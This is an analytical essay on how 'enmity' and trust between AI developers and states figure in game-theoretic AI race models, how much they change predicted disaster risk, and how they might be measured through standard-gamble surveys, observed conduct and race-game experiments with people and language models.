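# Measuring enmity and trust between competing AI developers and states

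## What do enmity and trust mean in a model of an AI race?

A race model is a mathematical model of competitors who each want to build a powerful AI system first and can get there sooner by taking less care. The competitors may be developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, or states, in practice mostly the United States and China. Race models usually include a number, commonly called enmity and written e, for how much worse off a competitor is when another succeeds instead. People who build these models tend to choose a value for e without measuring it. To measure it, they would first have to decide what it includes, since much of it has nothing to do with hatred. They would also have to separate it from distrust, which can start a race even between competitors who bear each other no ill will.

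### Teams, scores and payoffs

Later work keeps returning to the model in *Racing to the precipice*, an eight-page paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a technical report (2013), and the journal *AI & Society* published the final version (2016).

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a single number that combines its talent, money and know-how. The model draws c at random, with every value between 0 and a ceiling μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster.

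Suppose team A has capability 0.9 and chooses safety 0.8, while team B has capability 0.7 and chooses safety 0.5. A scores 0.1 (0.9 − 0.8) and B scores 0.2 (0.7 − 0.5). B wins despite being less capable, and everyone faces a 50% chance of disaster.

The higher the ceiling μ, the more ability matters relative to corner-cutting, because the teams' capabilities tend to be further apart and skimping on safety helps a team less. If μ is small, even a modest cut in safety can put a team ahead of its rivals.

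Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0, the team does not care who builds the AI as long as it is built safely. At e = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret values in between as percentages, so at e = 0.4 a team regards another's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

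If a team's enmity is above 1, it would rather see a disaster than a rival's win. Armstrong and colleagues mention such teams but leave them out of the model. They also assume that all teams feel the same enmity towards each other, though they note in a footnote that it could vary. This assumption is harmless in a game with interchangeable players, but it greatly simplifies the actual industry, where an American company may mind losing to a Chinese company far more, or far less, than losing to another American one.

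To predict what the teams will do, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one per team, such that no team could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be terrible for every team. The authors suggest that real teams might reach one gradually, with each reducing its safety a little, the others reducing theirs in response, and so on until further reductions no longer benefit them. The danger at equilibrium depends partly on e, and a lower e always makes it safer.

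### What the number contains

A team that wins at safety level s can expect a payoff of s. If a rival wins at the same safety level, the team can expect (1 − e) × s, where e is enmity. The difference, e × s, is the team's only reason to want to win in this model. The model has no separate terms for profit or prestige, so e has to include everything a team would lose by coming second.

So a start-up can have very high enmity even if nobody there dislikes its rivals. If all the customers go to whoever finishes first, and second place returns nothing to investors, then a rival's success is about as bad for the company financially as a disaster, and e is close to 1. A government's e could be similarly high purely because it fears military inferiority.

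The wording of the 2013 report suggests the emotional reading of enmity. It refers to hate, and its passage on enmity ends with the line "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." But the remedies in that passage are building trust, sharing technologies, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims, and not all of these work by changing feelings. A merger, for example, lowers e because the would-be loser now owns part of the winner, whatever the two teams think of each other.

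Later modellers have mostly stopped using the word "enmity". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, use a "winner's advantage" W, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W. They say W reflects hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly victory turns into military advantage. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, give the first mover a payoff A and the second mover a payoff B. They list influence over standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage as the gains from going first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the Armstrong model as showing that the value of arriving first can weaken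 the incentive to be safe, without mentioning ill feeling.

Bova and colleagues supply the best case for this broader reading, because enmity falls in their model without any change in how the firms feel about each other. They study a windfall clause, a promise by developers to give away a share τ of any enormous profits from AI. The firms then compete for a smaller prize, and the enmity that governs their behaviour is multiplied by (1 − τ) / (1 − τd), where d is how bad a firm finds the donations on the same scale from 0 to 1. (A firm that loves the chosen causes has a d near 0.) If e = 0.8, the firms pledge half the profits, and d = 0.4, the factor is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and effective enmity drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

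Enmity, e, also depends on how bad a company thinks disaster would be. The model measures payoffs relative to disaster, so e is the gap between winning and losing to a rival, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If a company values winning at 100, a rival's win at 20 and disaster at 0, its enmity is 80/100 = 0.8. If it comes to think that disaster would be far worse, say −300, its enmity falls to 80/400 = 0.2, even though its view of the rival has not changed.

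Roussel and colleagues separate these two gaps. They measure the harm from catastrophe as C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, and let C exceed 1. They present this as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, but it only changes the units of the payoffs. On the older scale, W and C combine into e = W / (1 + C), and all four thresholds in their appendix depend on W and C only through that ratio. A winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with C = 4 is therefore equivalent to an enmity of 0.2. Separating W and C is still useful because it distinguishes different causes of a change in enmity. A convincing warning about loss of control raises C, and a profit-sharing deal lowers W. Both lower e, so someone who could observe only e couldn't tell which had happened.

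### A preference, a belief, an incentive and an act

People who call two companies or two countries enemies may mean any of four things. Enmity, in the sense above, is a preference among outcomes. Distrust is a belief about what the rival wants or will do, and unlike a preference, it can be factually wrong. Competition is the incentive that a situation creates to get ahead. Hostile conduct is an act, such as a lawsuit, an export ban or a theft of files.

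Enmity strengthens a team's incentive to cut safety, but whether a cut benefits the team also depends on how many teams there are. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, that every team has safety 0.8, and that e = 0.5 and μ = 1. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the team gains 0.004 from the higher chance of winning. But the cut also adds a point of disaster risk to all the cases in which the team would have won anyway. With two teams, those are half the cases, so the team loses 0.005, which is more than it gains. With five teams, they are a fifth of the cases, so the team loses only 0.002 and the cut is worthwhile, even though the teams' preferences are the same.

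Distrust can look like enmity too. In the model, 1 − e is the value of a rival's *safe* success. A developer with e = 0 is content for any competent team to win, but would still want to stop a team it thought reckless. If it thought that team had an even chance of avoiding disaster, the team's victory would be worth 0.5 to it. A rival's guaranteed safe victory is worth the same to a developer with e = 0.5, so the two developers might look equally hostile from outside.

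Outsiders can see a competitor's acts, but different motives can produce the same act. A government that blocks the sale of chips to another country may want that country to suffer, may fear what it would do with the chips, or may only want its own firms to keep their lead. Good behavior doesn't rule out enmity either, since even a strongly hostile competitor may hold back for fear of retaliation.

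### Trust, and racing for want of it

The 2013 model has no symbol for trust. Its teams may not know one another's capabilities, but they always know one another's enmity, so they have nothing to be suspicious about. A definition of trust has to come from international relations. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), as quoted by Wheeler (2008), Andrew Kydd defines trust as a belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation. Mistrust is the belief that the other side would rather exploit cooperation than return it. In Kydd's models, trust is a matter of degree. Each side assigns a probability to the other being the cooperative type, and cooperates once that probability is high enough.

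Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, thinks this misses what trust is. He follows the philosopher Martin Hollis, who distinguished predicting that others will do us no harm from trusting them to do what is right. On this view, relying on a partner who keeps a bargain only while it benefits them is not trust. That may well be correct about trust between people, but players in a race model decide only by expected payoffs, so such a model can represent only the predictive kind. Kydd's wording does need to add that the rival will also act on its preference. A rival that would much rather cooperate may race anyway because it doubts the other side.

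In a simple example, two labs have equal capability and low enmity (e = 0.2). Each can be careful (s = 1) or rush (s = 0.8, a one-in-five chance of disaster if it wins). If both choose the same option, each wins half the time. If only one rushes, that one wins. When both are careful, a lab has an even chance of a payoff of 1 for winning or 0.8 for losing, which averages 0.90. Similar sums give the other payoffs.

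| A lab's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| It rushes | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Both labs most prefer the top left outcome, where both are careful. Whatever its rival does, though, a lab does better by doing the same, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Being careful and rushing have the same expected payoff when a lab puts the chance of a careful rival at 4/9, or about 44%. If both labs think the chance is a third, both rush, and each gets 0.72 instead of the 0.90 it would have had if both had been careful, even though neither cares very much about beating the other.

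Enmity sets how much trust the labs need. At an enmity of e = 0.1, a lab will be careful if it thinks there is at least a 21% chance that its rival will be careful too. At e = 0.3, that chance must be at least 71%. Above 0.4 no amount of trust is enough, because a lab does better by rushing even if its rival is certain to be careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call the situation at lower enmity, where enough trust makes a lab careful, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

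Researchers disagree about which of the two describes the real contest. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China face a trust dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, the race also brings a serious risk of war, of losing control of the system, and of giving whoever runs it unchecked power at home. A state that saw this would race only if it expected the other to, and even verification well short of perfect could keep both sides to an agreement not to race. For Abraham and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the advantage of going first exceeds the perceived risk. Countries accelerate when it does, and cooperation becomes more stable when it does not. Roussel and colleagues find that either situation can arise, with the unavoidable race most likely when the two sides are nearly level.

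The two-lab example also depends on each lab having only two options. In the 2013 model, a team can cut its safety slightly, and between evenly matched teams a slight cut is enough to win, so they cannot sustain mutual care however much they trust each other. Roussel and colleagues get their trust dilemma partly by replacing that sliding scale with a choice between racing and pausing, which they consider closer to how governments decide.

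The model also depends on what counts as cooperation. In the example, somebody still builds the AI and somebody still loses, even when both sides cooperate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay of August 2026, instead defines cooperation as nobody building superintelligence and both sides keeping what they have. Under that definition, how bad losing would be doesn't affect whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. That depends on the value of winning and on the probability and severity of a disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of disaster reaches 10%. Fear of losing still matters in this game, but only because it raises the level of trust each side needs before it will hold back.

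## How much does enmity change the danger that the models predict?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, less enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but the size of the effect depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The paper covers three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everyone's. The same drop in enmity can remove all of the danger in the first case and hardly any in the second.

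### How much care the teams take

When nobody knows any capability, all n teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, s = μ/(en), where e is enmity and μ is the ceiling on capability. The formula comes from the trade-off described in the previous section, between a better chance of winning and a riskier victory. For each unit of safety a team gives up, the gain is es/μ and the loss is 1/n, and teams stop cutting when the two are equal. (If a formula gives a number above 1, the teams are fully safe.) In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth that teams didn't know their own capability. Researchers knew their budgets and staff, but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

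When each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses the safety level s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), so stronger teams take more care. A strong team would probably win without cutting safety, so cutting it would mostly make those wins more dangerous. A weak team has less to lose because it would rarely win otherwise. The most capable team always wins in this equilibrium, so a disaster is most likely when all the teams happen to be weak.

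When all teams have full information, only the top two matter. The leader's safety is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team and e is the enmity between them. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader were any safer than that, the second team would undercut it. For example, with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2. The second team could win only by dropping its safety to 0.1, and winning would then be worth 0.1 to it, the same as losing (0.5 × 0.2).

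### What a lower enmity buys

Suppose there are two teams and μ = 0.5, so that cutting corners helps a lot compared with skill. The formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only their own | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Everyone's | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The first row is 1 − s. In the second row, the better of two random capabilities between 0 and 0.5 averages 1/3, so the winner's safety averages (1/3)/(1 + e). In the third row, the average lead is 1/6, so the leader's safety averages (1/6)/e. At e = 0.25 this formula gives 2/3, but safety can't exceed 1 in the quarter of races where the lead is above 0.25, so the average is 0.58.

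So the value of measuring or lowering enmity depends on what the competitors know. Finding that e was 0.25 rather than 0.5 would lower the predicted risk by 50 percentage points in the first row and by less than 5 in the second. The windfall pledge in the previous section's example, which cut effective enmity from 0.8 to 0.5, would reduce the risk by about 19 points if no team knew any capability, 12.5 if every team knew all of them, and 4 if each team knew only its own.

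These figures apply only to two teams and a low μ. With five teams, the zero in the top right corner becomes 0.60. With two teams and μ = 2, skill matters much more, and enmity has a large effect even when teams know only their own capability. The risk then falls from 0.33 at e = 1 to 0.13 at e = 0.25.

The real industry probably falls somewhere between the first row and the third. Developers publish test results for their models, so they know a fair amount about who is ahead, but nobody knows what the last steps to a very powerful AI will require.

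The first row is always the safest. Teams that learn more about their own and each other's progress become more dangerous, a result that Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Openness meant to build trust could therefore also add to the danger. For example, inspections that reassured two rivals about each other's safety practices might also show them how close the race was. But Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust, and so hinder any agreement to leave the equilibrium.

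### Why do teams with no enmity still race?

At e = 0, the formula for teams that know only their own capability becomes s(x) = x. Two teams with μ = 0.5 would then face a 67% chance of disaster even though neither cares who wins. This result is strange because both teams would get the maximum payoff of 1, whoever won, if they were fully safe. In the other two cases, zero enmity leads to full safety.

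At e = 0, the model no longer has a single solution. In general, the equilibrium has to satisfy x·s′ + e(n − 1)s = x, where s′ is how quickly safety rises with capability. With e = 0 this only requires s′ = 1, so s = x + C works for any constant C. In all of these solutions, stronger teams' extra care exactly cancels their extra capability, and every team ends up with the same score. That contradicts an assumption behind the equation, that more capable teams have higher scores. Full safety for everyone is also an equilibrium, since no team can improve on a payoff of 1. Because s(x) = x is only one of many solutions, and a particularly bad one, it isn't a reason to think that indifferent teams would race.

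The risk is still about 67% at e = 0.01, so the result doesn't depend on enmity being exactly zero. At e = 0.01, the formula is the only smooth solution in which stronger teams score higher. Scores are nearly tied, so each team is tempted to overtake many possible rivals with a tiny cut in safety, even though it barely minds losing.

However, when enmity is very low, a team gains very little by being the first to leave full safety. If one team is fully safe and e = 0.01, the other can gain at most 0.00005 by cutting safety, or one twenty-thousandth of the value of success. Teams that ignored such small gains would both stay fully safe. At e = 0.25, the most a team can gain is about 0.03, which is harder to ignore. The middle row of the table is therefore right for teams that act on any gain, however small, but it probably overstates the danger between real teams with very low enmity.

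### Models that replace enmity or leave it out

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two states choose between racing and pausing, and their choices change at thresholds of enmity rather than gradually. As the previous section showed, the winner's advantage W and the cost of lost control C combine into e = W/(1 + C), so the results can go on the same scale. For two evenly matched states, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and the lower of the paper's two settings for technological uncertainty, both race if e is above about 0.39. If e is below about 0.10, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, they face a trust dilemma, in which each pauses only if it expects the other to.

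A fall in enmity from 1 to 0.4 would therefore achieve nothing here, while a further fall to 0.35 would make a mutual pause possible. A rough estimate of e could be good enough if it falls clearly within one of the three ranges. The thresholds also differ between the two sides if one is ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides do the same thing, it pauses even against a racing rival once e is below about 0.43, but the laggard won't join the pause until e is below about 0.22.

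*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* changes a different result, that competitors who don't mind losing are safe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. More research gets a lab to the finish sooner but raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. The paper asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a lab would accept it. The answer for racing labs is 0.083, which has three parts:

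- 0.0025 comes from discounting, the ordinary preference for getting profits sooner.
- 0.005 comes from the hazard externality. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, because it chooses its own speed and not the others'.
- 0.075 comes from the contest, meaning the better odds of winning the commercial prize.

A common rule for all three labs would accept the delay for just 0.0025.

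The contest is the closest thing to enmity in this model, since it covers what a lab loses when a rival comes first. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when labs race and 6% when they follow a common rule. Removing the contest lowers the 75% to 12%. The risk stays above 6% even when labs have nothing to gain by beating each other, because each still ignores part of the danger it creates.

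The share of the danger that the contest explains depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the two figures are 69% and 20%. The order matters because the two forces multiply, since a lab that counts a third of the hazard is three times as responsive to every other reason to hurry. The paper assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so these figures don't measure how much real labs want to win.

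It also concludes that if every lab published its findings at once, labs would slow to the speed of the common rule. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' apparently opposite conclusion about openness, because the two results concern different kinds of information. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a leader a reason to hurry, but when labs share the research itself, nobody has a lead to protect.

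*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a danger that doesn't depend on a race. The paper predicts that the cost of automating work will fall much faster than the cost of having people check it. Companies would then profit from deploying AI whose output nobody has verified, since they would keep the gains and the rest of society would share the harm. Competition adds to the pressure to deploy, but companies that were indifferent to each other's success would still have this incentive. The paper's proposed remedies are cheaper verification and legal liability, neither of which works by making competitors friendlier.

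The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors build evolutionary models, in which players copy successful strategies instead of calculating an equilibrium. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams decide at each step whether to follow safety precautions. A team that ignores them moves faster and wins the whole prize against a careful rival, while two careful teams share it. A careful team that loses keeps the income it earned along the way but gets nothing from the winner's success. The model therefore has no equivalent of 1 − e and can't represent a change in how the teams value each other's success. Unsafe behaviour depends instead on how much speed it adds and what it risks.

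### People and language models in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a version of this game with people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. A player who chose Safe earned 1 point if the rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

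The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or both players won 50 if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A setback hurt only the player who had it. The loser kept their points from the rounds but got no prize, even if the winner had a setback.

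A player can choose Unsafe in this game without disliking the rival. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, we can compare two plans, always choosing Safe and always choosing Unsafe. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, Safe earns 59 points and Unsafe about 49 on average. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, Safe earns about 5 and Unsafe about 27. A player who cares only about their own points would therefore choose Safe if they expected the rival to play Safe, and Unsafe if they expected Unsafe, so what looks like hostility could be distrust.

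Neither of the experiment's main preregistered predictions came true. Players in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60% group, and players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. The first result also conflicts with the evolutionary model, which at its main settings predicts that 98% of choices will be Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% and only 2% at 90%. The researchers got a better fit by allowing for much more random behaviour in the model.

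The clearest pattern came from an unplanned analysis. In the simpler regressions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. In the most detailed regression, players who were further ahead were clearly less likely to choose Unsafe only when both players had just chosen Safe (p = 0.048). Leaders who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do it again.

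Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, then ran the game on seven language models, each playing against itself, and compared 420 of their action sequences with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
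| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but its behaviour was different. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but one of the worst predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's. People also varied more. An algorithm sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, and the human sequences included all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

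There is also some doubt about whether the models understood the game. In a detailed comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model outside the comparison, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. The seven models in the comparison may well be better at this, but the test doesn't show that they are.

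We can learn little about enmity from either experiment. When a player responds to an Unsafe move with another, the motive could be retaliation, fear of losing the prize, or a guess that the rival will do it again, and all three would produce the same data. Pham and colleagues wrote some prompts telling a model that its company's executive believed rivals do better through mutual restraint, and others saying the executive believed they do better only at each other's expense. Neither study comes closer to varying attitudes towards a rival, but the paper reports no results for those prompts. It does report that telling models to be more or less willing to take risks changed their share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, so the response to a hostile prompt might show only that models follow instructions. Detecting enmity in people or models would require a game in which players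 can give up some of their own points to change how many their rival gets.

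## How could enmity be estimated from what people say and do?

To measure how bad an illness is compared with death, health economists often ask a question about risk called the standard gamble. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* traces the method to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

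*Societal preference values for advanced melanoma health states* used the standard gamble in interviews in Britain and Australia. Each respondent imagined being in a certain state of health and chose between staying in it and taking a gamble with probability p of full health and 1 − p of death. The interviewer varied p until the respondent had no preference. If that happened at p = 0.9, the state was worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

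### Asking about a gamble

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's own success is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's safe success 1 − e. The rival's success is in the same position as the illness, somewhere between the best outcome and the worst. The paper contains no method for measuring e, but one follows from its payoffs:

1. Offer a competitor a choice between a rival's safe success, worth 1 − e, and a gamble on its own success.
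2. The gamble leads to the competitor's own success with probability p and to disaster otherwise, so it is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.
3. Vary p until the competitor has no preference. Then p = 1 − e, so e = 1 − p.

Since 1 − p is the chance of disaster, enmity is the largest risk of disaster that the competitor would accept to keep the rival from winning. If it would accept a risk of up to 20%, then e = 0.2. Because e also depends on how bad the disaster would be, two surveys are comparable only if they describe the same disaster.

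### Separating enmity from distrust

This derivation assumes that the rival's system is certain to be safe. If the competitor thinks the system is safe only with probability r, the rival's victory is worth r(1 − e), and the largest acceptable risk becomes 1 − r(1 − e). With r = 0.7, a competitor whose enmity e is only 0.2 would accept a 44% risk of disaster (1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44).

The 0.44 is its apparent enmity, which mixes enmity with distrust of the rival's safety. A competitor with no enmity would give the same answer if it thought the rival had a 56% chance of avoiding disaster. But proof that the rival's system was safe would lower the first competitor's answer from 44% to 20%, and the second's to zero.

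Two survey questions could separate enmity from distrust. For Americans, they might read:

> Question 1: Suppose there are only two possibilities. In the first, a Chinese company builds the first AI that is far more capable than people. Inspectors have proved that it is safe, meaning that it will do what its owners want. In the second, an American company builds this AI first. It might go out of control and kill at least ten million people around the world, but otherwise it will do what its owners want. I would prefer the second as long as the chance of this disaster was no higher than ___%.

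> Question 2: Now suppose that nobody has inspected the Chinese company's AI. If it is unsafe, it will cause the same disaster. Everything else stays the same. I would prefer the American company to build the AI first as long as its AI had at most a ___% chance of causing the disaster.

The first answer is e, and the second is apparent enmity. Dividing (1 − second answer) by (1 − first answer) gives r. For answers of 20% and 44%, r is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.7. If the second answer is lower than the first, the respondent has probably misunderstood, since an uninspected system can't be safer than one that inspectors have proved safe. If the first answer is 100%, r can't be calculated, because someone who thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster has no reason to care whether the rival is safe.

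Even the first answer can reflect fear as well as dislike. A safe AI does what its owners want, and that may be what the respondent is afraid of. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the argument that countries will threaten to sabotage each other's superintelligence projects. One premise is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. A Chinese official who believed this could have an enmity close to 1 without disliking Americans. To find out how much of e comes from this fear, researchers could add a third question, in which a reliable treaty stops the winner from using its AI against other countries.

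Existing surveys have asked related questions, but none of the following gives a value for e:

- In a 2024 poll reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over moving as fast as possible to be the first country to get it. The question didn't state the risk of either approach.
- RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a question about how concerned people would be if China became the world leader. Dislike of China and doubts about its safety standards could both raise the answer.
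- The closest question is in a survey of national-security practitioners summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which compares the risk of an AI catastrophe with the most that respondents would tolerate to maintain American leadership. It doesn't specify whether the country that would lead instead has a safe system.

### How far can the answers be trusted?

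These are difficult questions, but patients have answered similar ones on paper. Blome, Kähler and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire*, asked 150 melanoma patients in Germany for the highest risk of sudden death they would accept to avoid various side effects and outcomes of the disease. About 11% gave answers in an illogical order, such as rating blindness in both eyes as better than blindness in one. The rate was almost the same in an earlier study that used computerised interviews. The two studies' average values differed by at most 0.02, but their medians differed by up to 0.21. A single written question may therefore be good enough for estimating a group's average, but less reliable for estimating its median.

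The wording of a question can also change the answer. Blome and colleagues suspected that patients would have accepted more risk if they had been asked about the chance of survival instead of the chance of death. In a survey about AI, the same change would make e look higher even if people felt no differently about the rival.

People also tend to mind losses more than they value equal gains, which makes them reluctant to gamble. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (*QALYs without bias*, 2019) studied 97 students and found that the median student gave losses twice as much weight as gains. Correcting for this and for the way people misjudge probabilities lowered the average value of one mild illness from 0.75 to 0.51. If answers about a rival's success had the same bias, the equivalent correction would raise estimated enmity from 0.25 to 0.49.

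With only the correction for losses, their formula gives e = λa / (1 − a + λa), where a is the accepted risk and λ is how heavily losses weigh compared with gains. If a = 0.2 and λ = 2, then e is 0.33 instead of 0.2. But the correction assumes that respondents measure gains and losses from the certain outcome, the rival's victory. Americans who take their country's lead for granted may see both the rival's victory and a disaster as losses. Doubling the weight of both would leave their answer unchanged, so the correction would overstate their enmity.

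### Working backwards from conduct

Competitors may refuse to answer such questions, or give whatever answer suits them. Their enmity, e, can instead be inferred from what they do. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, so e = Δ/s. A lead of 0.1 and a safety level of 0.4 would imply an enmity of 0.25.

Real leads could be measured in months, rather than on a scale from 0 to 1, if each month spent on precautions made the system safer by the same amount. Enmity would then be the lead divided by the delay the leader accepts for safety. If a company is three months ahead and spends six months on precautions, then e = 3/6 = 0.5. If the company is already completely safe, this figure is only an upper limit, because lower enmity couldn't make it any safer.

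The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it, so the e in this formula is the second team's enmity. That makes no difference in the original model, where all teams have the same e. But if an American company were ahead of a Chinese one, its caution would show how much it thought the Chinese company minded losing, not how much the American company itself would mind.

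The method also requires knowing how much testing delayed a model's release and how much it reduced the risk. Nobody outside the companies can measure either well, even if they know how long the testing took. Leads are uncertain too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. The public is divided on who is ahead. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were level, and a third weren't sure. If the lead in the example is between one and five months, and the delay between four and eight, then e could be anything from 0.13 to 1.25.

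Even perfect measurements wouldn't distinguish hostility from ambition. If a government promised a huge contract to whichever company finished first, the companies would cut their testing, just as they would if they came to hate each other.

To isolate attitudes, researchers would have to change the rival and keep the prize and the lead the same. They could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's race game. In that game, competitors saw the same information and the researchers recorded every move, so the players' safety choices and the lead were known. But players knew nothing about who they were playing against. In a new version, researchers could tell some American players that their competitor was Chinese and others that their competitor was American, and ask them all what they expected the competitor to do next. If, among players who expected the same move, those facing Chinese competitors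 chose Unsafe more often, hostility would explain the difference better than distrust.

### Whose enmity counts?

Within a company or country, the leader, staff, government agencies and public may all feel differently about a rival, so researchers must choose whose enmity to measure. A race model is meant to predict what competitors will do, so it needs the enmity of whoever decides how much care to take. Health economists make a similar choice between asking patients and asking the public, but for a different purpose. *Societal preference values for advanced melanoma health states* reports that Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence recommends asking the public, which may be right for deciding how a health service should spend its money.

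Sometimes very few people make the decision. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to judge how likely an atomic explosion was to set the air on fire and kill everyone, and whether the project should go ahead despite that risk. A poll of the American public would have been a poor guide to his decision.

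When several people share a decision, how to combine their enmities depends on how they decide. Suppose two evenly matched states each have three senior officials, with enmities of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.85. The average is 0.4, which is just high enough to make both states race in the example from Roussel and colleagues in the previous section. But if the officials vote, the one at 0.3 decides the outcome, and at that level both states would pause if they trusted each other to. If racing requires all three to agree, the official at 0.05 will block it whatever the other state does. If any one of them can start a race alone, the state's enmity is effectively that of the official at 0.85.

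A company's chief executive may decide when to release a model, but staff can threaten to leave and an agency may be able to block the release. The attitudes of staff and agencies should therefore count to the extent that they can change the decision. The public's attitude matters mostly through elections and purchases, so it is a weak guide to a choice a company makes in private.

Officials may also answer differently when speaking for a country than for themselves. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, a paper about how adults value children's health, cites several studies in which people worried less about losses when deciding for someone else. A correction based on people's choices about their own lives could therefore be too large for officials.

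### Testing a proxy

Leaders are unlikely to answer a standard gamble honestly, so most evidence about their enmity will come from indirect measures, or proxies, such as speeches or lawsuits. *Measurement Validity* (2002), an article on methods in political science, distinguishes disputes about what a concept means from disputes about how to measure it. Whether enmity should include lost profits is a dispute about meaning. Once the meaning is settled, researchers can test in several ways whether a count of lawsuits tracks enmity.

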